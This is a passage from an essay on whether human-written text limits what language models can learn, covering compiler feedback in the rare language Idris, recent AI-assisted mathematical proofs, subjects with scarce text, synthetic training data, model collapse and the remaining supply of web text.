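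The researchers then tried several kinds of help on the exercises that GPT-5 had failed. In the most thorough version, they compiled each program, gave the model the compiler's error messages and asked for a correction. Once a program compiled, they ran the tests and returned any failures in the same way, for up to 20 rounds in all.

| Help given to GPT-5 | Exercises solved, out of 56 | Share |
|---|---|---|
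| None | 22 | 39% |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, one round or five | 27 | 48% |
| A guide to common errors, which GPT-5 had written from its own mistakes | 30 | 54% |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 | 61% |
| Compiler messages and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 | 96% |

The published gains imply that GPT-5 solved 23 exercises without help, not 22, but that hardly matters beside the size of the improvement.

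Most of the original errors were superficial. The compiler reported 123 undefined names and 111 ambiguous expressions, but only 11 mismatched types. In one exercise, GPT-5 had used a line beginning "| otherwise", which is correct in Haskell, a related language with far more public code. GPT-5 had probably borrowed the syntax from Haskell, and it corrected the program after five rounds of compiler messages. This fits the earlier finding that a model can build a rare skill largely from common parts. The compiler's messages also identified the faulty line, which the general rules in the Idris manual could not do.

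Some of the gain could come from having more attempts. Li and Krishnamachari didn't report how many exercises GPT-5 would have solved in 20 fresh attempts without any messages (its pass@20). But GPT-5 did no better with five rounds of feedback from the exercise website than with one, so the number of rounds can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also warn that GPT-5's training text may have included solutions to some of the exercises.

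GPT-5 didn't learn Idris permanently, because its parameters stayed the same. In a new conversation without a compiler, it would be back at 39%. But the experiment does show that feedback during use can make up for a gap in the training text. Each error message gave the model information about Idris that it had not learned, or could not recall, from human-written text.

### Learning without human examples

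The best-known argument for training without human data comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned by playing against itself and surpassed human players. It had the rules but no records of human play. Yue and colleagues cite such successes as the source of the hope that language models could keep improving themselves.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from feedback. Two programs that play at random still finish their game, and one of them wins, so they can learn from the first game onward. They can also play as many new games as computing power allows. A language model that began by producing random tokens, however, would almost never produce a correct proof, so nearly every reward would be zero. Yue and colleagues mention the vast number of possible texts as one reason training may fail to find new solutions.

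Pretraining on human text gets around this difficulty because it makes sensible attempts likely enough that some succeed. After that, human examples need not limit what the model can learn. People still have to provide problems at the right level and a reliable way to score the attempts.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In mathematics, as in Go, a program can check the result. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies that each step follows from accepted rules. If a model produces a correct proof of something nobody had proved, it can't have copied that proof from its training text.

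Reinforcement learning helped models reach this level. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, the company described it as a general-purpose model that drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning and used a lot of computing power while answering.

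In May 2026, another general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Erdős thought that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found a better one. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies.

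The proof drew heavily on human literature. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that its tools had been standard in number theory for decades, but the mathematicians involved had considered it far-fetched to apply them to this geometry problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. That sounds like what Abreu and colleagues studied, combining knowledge from different authors, but on a much larger scale. The proof also needed a trick with the choice of number systems, though, and Will Sawin of Princeton writes that no human found it obvious why this would work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Wood points out that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model hadn't credited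 them.

On 26 October, OpenAI published a model's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so its focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the model proved it in every dimension. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese report that paraphrases the company's statement, describes the key step as constructing a new auxiliary equation. The model finished the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

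On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Lean also confirmed this result. Researchers widely believed the hypothesis and had based hundreds of papers on it, but an argument that passes a strict check can outweigh any number of texts that assume the opposite. This makes the disproof a particularly clear case against the idea that a model can only return the consensus of its training text.

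### The search for a singularity

The fullest account of the search behind a proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. The question had been open for about 90 years.

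About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once for 88 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote around 130 billion tokens, half as many as in talkie's training corpus. They suggested ideas, ran code and consulted stored online information, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

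GPT-6 Astra, a different model, then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. Lean made the proof trustworthy, but the search seems to have depended mainly on the agents' judgment of which ideas were promising and on the code they ran. That judgment must have come from training, though OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the search how much came from human text and how much from rewarded attempts.

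Human mathematicians were also close to solving the problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two of these problems had been solved. Such rumours are useful information because they suggest that an attempt is worth making.

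Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related questions for almost a year, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In an account quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on, or had access to, the sessions in which the two had entered their drafts. He says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. If the training text included their unpublished drafts, the proof would owe more to Buckmaster and Alpöge than its authorship suggests.

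It is also hard to reconstruct the model's reasoning from what it wrote. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

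The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. It states that certain points where the function equals zero all lie on one line. Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and that specialists confirmed it the next day using several independent checking programs.

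Very few people had expected this so soon. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date for a solution. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he had said that mathematicians prize the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

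Alpöge's letter about the proof, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

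Alpöge gives one example. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. The two collaborators decided to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this single line to astonish other mathematicians.

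The starting point was therefore a human argument, but some of the other material was very recent and came from AI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes OpenAI's proof that day of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as an important stepping stone. Before then, in an earlier attempt, an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says that Claude drew on decades of research by mathematicians.

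### What the proofs mean for the dispute

These results don't directly refute Yue and colleagues. Testing their conclusion on the Navier–Stokes proof would require giving the base model the same number of agents and hours, which would cost millions of dollars. Even then, pass@k would be the wrong measure, because it counts separate attempts, while the agents exchanged messages and could build on each other's partial results. Reinforcement learning may have contributed mostly by making each small step reliable, as in the five-step example. If so, both sides are partly right, because the base model could have been capable of the individual steps but not of a proof made of thousands of them.

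The proofs are harder to reconcile with the view that text limits what a model can learn. They are consistent only with the weaker form of the coverage claim, that a model learns what its text implies. Textbook definitions and axioms imply every theorem anyone will ever prove from them, so under the weaker claim a model could still learn far more mathematics than people know.

The ceiling claim fails for these problems because nobody whose writing was in the training text had solved them. People still contributed a great deal. They had developed most of the known tools, and a skilled mathematician chose the direction for the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand all the arguments in the proof he announced.

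## Subjects with little human text

The recent proofs came from a subject with an enormous literature and a program that can check every step. Few subjects have both. If ability depended only on the amount of text, models would be good at subjects people have written a lot about and poor at others, no matter how easily anyone could check an answer. Testing that claim requires comparing subjects by how much text exists on them and by how easily a person or program can tell whether an answer is right. Ease of checking matters because reinforcement learning needs attempts that can be scored.

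### Five subjects on two scales

| Subject | Human text | Checking an answer | Recent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Plentiful | Cheap: a program compares the answer or verifies the proof | 98% on very hard problems |
| Idris, a rare programming language | Scarce | Cheap: a compiler and tests | 39% of exercises alone, 96% with compiler messages and failed tests |
| Santali, an Indian language with its own script | Scarce | Costly: a fluent reader | 13.7 times as many tokens as English |
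| Laboratory biology | Plentiful on results, scarcer on practice | Costly: an experiment | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Everyday office work | Plentiful in general, scarce on any one workplace | Costly: someone who knows the job | No model at an employee's standard on any task |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the mathematics score, which comes from the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problem collection. The score fits the abundance claim, but it would fit equally well with a claim that models are more capable in subjects where answers are easy to check.

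GPT-5 did badly at Idris when it worked alone, as the abundance claim predicts, but with feedback from the compiler and tests it solved nearly every exercise, even though nobody had written any more Idris for it to learn from. Two newer cases are similar. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. The writer knew of no public instructions for this, and the model worked out how to do it by reading the code of the two apps that control the keyboard. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%.

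The evidence for Santali is less direct, because Arimbur and colleagues' token count for GPT-5's tokenizer doesn't measure how well GPT-5 writes the language. Measuring that would take fluent readers, which is why Santali is at the costly end of the second scale.

Anthropic had teams plan difficult biology projects, some involving viruses that infect bacteria, with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. This is the same model as Fable, with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's system card, quotes the results. Of 16 participants in the virus exercise, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders found the model strong at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

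The same model did much better on a narrower biological problem. According to Hindustan Times, it accurately predicted the structure of 28 of 34 capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies. Researchers can check a predicted structure against one that has already been measured, but they have to run experiments to find out whether a laboratory plan works.

### Epoch's test of its own work

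The office-work result comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held their work to the standard for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

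In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including two new ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

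That last weakness is serious because a model that can't recognise better work can't reliably improve its own. A developer also couldn't simply use such a model to score attempts at this kind of task.

The large gap between two models that tie on benchmarks suggests that benchmarks miss much of what the work requires. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, whereas real work is messier. If so, models seem more able at tasks that are easy to check partly because those are the tasks on which people can measure ability.

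Scores on freelance work were even lower a year earlier. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that in October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of real projects, including product design and data analysis. That figure is out of date, and the rate is rising rapidly according to a later update from the same project, quoted by Human Progress.

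### Scarce text or costly checking

Text about software is plentiful, but only part of a program's quality is easy to check. *Notes*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Such tests can confirm that a program works, but not that its code will be easy to maintain. More text about programming would probably not close the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, because the models have already trained on so much of it.

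Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on other measures of ability but not on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. One explanation it suggests is that developers had not focused reinforcement learning, which is practice with scored attempts, on that setup.

But models can do well at tasks that are expensive to check, such as writing a legal brief or a sales forecast, which a program can't easily mark. In 2025, OpenAI had experts compare the work of models and professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector. In these tasks, the model was given all the instructions, data and requirements. Models did less well in occupations that depend on working out what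 a client really wants.

Developers can also pay to make checking cheaper. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data models need, estimates that each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts to produce worked examples and write marking schemes. A model may then apply a scheme to thousands of attempts. A subject's position on the second scale therefore depends partly on how much developers have spent on it.

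We can't yet tell the two explanations apart for small languages, laboratory practice and the routines of a particular office, because both conditions hold in all three. These conditions also tend to have the same cause. If nobody has written down how a team chooses which chart to publish, a model has no text to learn from and a grader has no written standard to apply.

The Idris study tested the effect of a reference manual separately from the effect of feedback. An office could do the same by giving its past reports and emails to one copy of a model and an expert's corrections to another.

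### Borrowing from larger languages

A model can learn some of what it needs for a small language from a large one. Huang and colleagues' utility rule helps explain why, although it describes a simplified network. Suppose English makes up 50% of the training text and a small language 0.01%. A feature that tracks who did what to whom might have a strength of 0.1 in both, for a utility of about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, nearly all of it from English. A feature for one of the small language's verb endings might have a strength of 1 there and none in English, for a utility of 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001, which is 500 times lower. The model can learn the first feature almost entirely from English, but it needs the small language's own text to learn the second.

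Developers rely on this effect. For *From Data to Device* (2026), Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues trained a German model with 2.7 billion parameters on 45% German, 45% English and 10% code. They cite a 2024 study in which using English as a pivot improved a model's performance in other languages.

In a controlled experiment by Zeng and colleagues, earlier training on ordinary English roughly halved the number of examples a model needed to learn sums with zero. The experiment did not test transfer between two human languages. A model learning a language with only a few thousand pages online might benefit in the same way, but those pages might still lack the words for most subjects.

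Facts can transfer if the model links the names in the two languages, but it doesn't always make that link. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the 2026 study of invented facts, examines this problem. A speaker of a small language may therefore get a fluent answer that lacks a fact the model could have given in English.

### Rewriting and expanding human text

If people haven't written enough text, a model can write more, most simply by rewriting what exists. Gold and colleagues used a classifier to grade the educational value of German web pages from 0 to 5. They took 84 billion tokens of text that scored between 1.5 and 2, just below their cutoff, and had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each page as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog. The rewritten text came to 73 billion tokens.

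They then trained one model on 20 billion tokens of the rewritten text and others on original text of different grades. The model trained on rewritten text scored about the same as those trained on original text above the cutoff, and clearly better than those trained on low-grade text. The rewriting model may have added knowledge of its own, so better wording may not explain the whole improvement. The tests were also German versions of common school-style tests, which should favour models trained on textbook-like text.

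Expanding a very small collection is harder. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, started with 265 articles and short books, or 1.3 million tokens. Even the smallest corpus that comparable recent projects used to adapt a model to a subject was about 10,000 times as large. Yang first tried paraphrasing the articles repeatedly, but further paraphrases soon added little. The more successful method works like this:

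1. GPT-4 reads an article and lists the important people, places, objects and ideas in it.
2. The program picks two or three items from the list, and GPT-4 describes how they are related in the article.
3. The program repeats this with many other combinations. An article with 30 items has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, so the descriptions differ much more than paraphrases do.
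4. Yang continues the pretraining of Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on all the descriptions. Some ordinary pretraining text goes into the mixture so that the model doesn't forget what it already knew.

GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times as many as the original articles contained. Yang tested Llama 3 on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles, without giving it access to them. Each doubling of the synthetic training text raised its accuracy by about the same number of points. Training on all of the text gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the articles available when it answered.

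GPT-4 is a stronger model than Llama 3, so it might have been passing on its own knowledge. But GPT-4 answered only 51% of the questions correctly without the articles, compared with 86% with them, so most of the specific facts must have come from the articles. GPT-4 contributed by restating those facts from many angles. This should help with a problem Calderon and colleagues found, in which a model has stored a fact but can't recall it when a question reverses it.

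In another experiment, Yang removed the stronger model. A program searched a fixed corpus for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and a tutorial on the same method. A model already trained on that corpus learned to write one document of a pair from the other, then generated new documents from the whole corpus. Yang trained a fresh model on the originals and the new documents together, and compared it with one trained only on repeated passes over the originals.

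The comparison model was trained on 20 times as much distinct human text. The synthetic documents gave 43% of the improvement in question answering that the additional human text gave at 3 billion parameters, and 58% at 6 billion. The rest of the improvement still depended on having more human text. Some of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, though these were rarer at the larger scale.

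### Form, content and computing power

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that synthetic text can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. A model can write thousands of summaries, which teach another model what a summary looks like. It can't supply the facts in those summaries or the patterns of a language, so these have to keep coming from people. The "bitter lesson" is Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Rogers replies that Sutton's comparison with games doesn't apply to language, because a program can generate new information about a game by playing it.

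The argument is hard to dispute for arbitrary facts and for the words of a language. If no document gives a woman's birthplace, a model that writes a million biographies of her will only repeat its guesses. If the Santali word for a tool is missing from a model's training text, the model can't work it out from English. The argument is therefore strongest for languages with little human text, which most need synthetic text.

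It is weaker for other kinds of content. Yang's synthetic descriptions added few facts to the articles, yet Llama 3 learned much more of what the articles said. Rogers might answer that the facts still came from people. That is true, but the model learned more of them without any additional human text.

Information theory seems at first to support Rogers. If a fixed program turns a text X into another text f(X), the new text can't contain more information in Claude Shannon's sense:

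H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

Here H is the average number of bits needed to record the text. A language model also makes random choices as it writes, but these add no facts about the world.

The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to extract the information, and a real learner has limited computing power. A compressed copy of Wikipedia contains everything in the original, but its bytes look almost random, and a model trained on them would learn very little English. Decompressing the file adds no information in Shannon's sense, yet it makes the text learnable. Synthetic text can have a similar effect by stating consequences that a model would not have worked out during training.

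A proof likewise adds nothing to the axioms for a reader with unlimited time, but it helps everyone else a great deal. The rules of Go and a source of random moves imply the whole record of a program's games against itself, but a network learns strategy much more easily from the games than from the rules. How much such derived material helps depends on the subject. The axioms of arithmetic imply endless true statements, but hardly any other Santali nouns can be worked out from a list of them.

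New facts also don't have to come from people. A compiler can reject a program, and an instrument can measure something nobody has written about. If a model can run the compiler or direct the instrument, it can record the results as synthetic text with new content.

### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text can also make models worse. If each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, rare material gradually disappears, an effect called model collapse.

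Suppose that 1,000 documents about birds include one that mentions a very rare species. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 documents of its own. The probability that none of them mentions the species is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

If that happens, the next model trains on no text about the bird, and no later model can recover it. If the text still mentions the bird, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The probability that it has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common birds remain in the text for much longer, so it may still look normal to a casual reader.

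Real models also make errors, and the next model learns those too. Sampling at a low temperature helps a model avoid individual writers' mistakes, but it also speeds up the loss of facts that only a few of them knew, because a model that always picks the most likely word never mentions a rare bird.

Keeping the human text in the training data prevents the bird from disappearing from it. If every model trains on the 1,000 original documents and the newest 1,000 synthetic ones, at least one of the 2,000 documents always mentions the bird. Each round also moves the bird's expected share halfway back to its original value, so chance losses don't build up. But if the amount of synthetic text keeps growing while the amount of human text stays fixed, the bird could become too rare for a small model to learn.

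Yang kept the original documents when training on synthetic ones, and both Yang's and Gold's methods start each new document from a human one, so they are much less prone to collapse than a chain of models each trained only on the previous one's output. Synthetic text can still contain errors, which are easier to find in some subjects than in others. A developer can run every synthetic Idris program through a compiler and discard those that fail, but finding the mistakes in a billion tokens of synthetic Santali would take a great many fluent readers.

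### How much text is left

Yang cites a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues to support the view that high-quality internet text is close to running out. When it will run out depends heavily on what counts as high quality. Mohri and colleagues put their full version of Common Crawl at 240 trillion tokens. Applying the survival rates from their small sample to that total gives a rough idea of how much text each level of filtering would leave.

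| Text kept | Share | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 240 trillion |
| Pages identified as English | 28.2% | 68 trillion |
| Pages that pass the RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 31 trillion |
| Pages that reach DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 5 trillion |

The lower figures are probably too high, because the full crawl contains many more duplicates than a small sample does. Even if they are accurate, a training run of 20 trillion tokens, the size of the mixtures for Nemotron 3 Ultra and the largest Trinity model, needs four times as much text as the strictest filter would leave. English web text has therefore run short by the strictest standard, though not by the loosest. However, Mohri's forecast implies that getting full value from the unfiltered crawl would take far more computing power than anyone has.

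Repeating the strictly filtered text four times would be just enough to cover the 20 trillion tokens, and would do the model little harm according to the earlier research on repetition. Books, scientific papers, computer code and private documents would add more. A forecast for the whole web is irrelevant to small languages, because developers can already use all the public text in them and still have too little.

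### How much text a learner needs

People learn from much less language than models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. It estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as many.

The essay argues that the human genome, at only about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the parameters of a leading model, in answer to the objection that evolution might have done the equivalent of pretraining. Another objection is that children also learn from sight and sound, which might bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The essay responds that people who are blind or deaf get less of this input but are no less intelligent.

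A further objection is that larger models learn more from each token. The loss formula that Merrill and colleagues used, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, puts a limit on how much this can help. For a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, the size term A/N^α equals β/α times the text term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with less text. The amount it would need, as a fraction of the original, is

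(1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the values from the 2022 Chinchilla study that the essay uses, this is about 0.12. A model of unlimited size would therefore need eight or nine times less text, close to the tenfold reduction that the essay gives but far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap. This limit applies only while the exponents stay the same, and a different design or training method could change them.

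The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, since no person learns dozens of languages and most of science and law from 200 million tokens. A fairer test would measure how much text a model needs to match one adult. A pretrained model can also sometimes learn quickly. Yang describes a model with 32 billion parameters that became competitive at reasoning after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Yang attributes this to an ability already latent in the model, so the result is evidence about drawing out an ability rather than learning a new subject.

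As the essay argues, poor learning efficiency matters less for common tasks, because a developer can pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. It matters most when the data can't be bought, as with a language that has few writers or a job that few people do.

### What the falling loss implies

Pretraining progress at OpenAI has sped up, whereas one would expect it to slow down if a shortage of text were holding it back. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76, where the mathematical breakthroughs began, to 0.70 would take nearly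 three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration could end when that backlog runs out.

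The curve may also be less reliable than it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, notes that the test text is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which could affect the comparison. It adds that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models became far more capable in that time, so most of the progress must have come from post-training and written reasoning. A shortage of new human text would not have stopped that kind of progress either.

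OpenAI thinks AI systems could make many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as they have in mathematics. Pretraining research suits these systems fairly well because a program can compute the loss at the end of each experiment. If the advances let a model learn more from each token, they would help most in subjects with little text.

We can learn little from this about poorly covered subjects, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code. Code is plentiful and easy to check, so a model could improve quickly on it while making little progress in Santali. Lu and Zhang also found that models with almost the same average loss can differ greatly in how well they learn rare facts. Separate loss curves for small languages and for laboratory notebooks would better show whether the recent gains extend to them.
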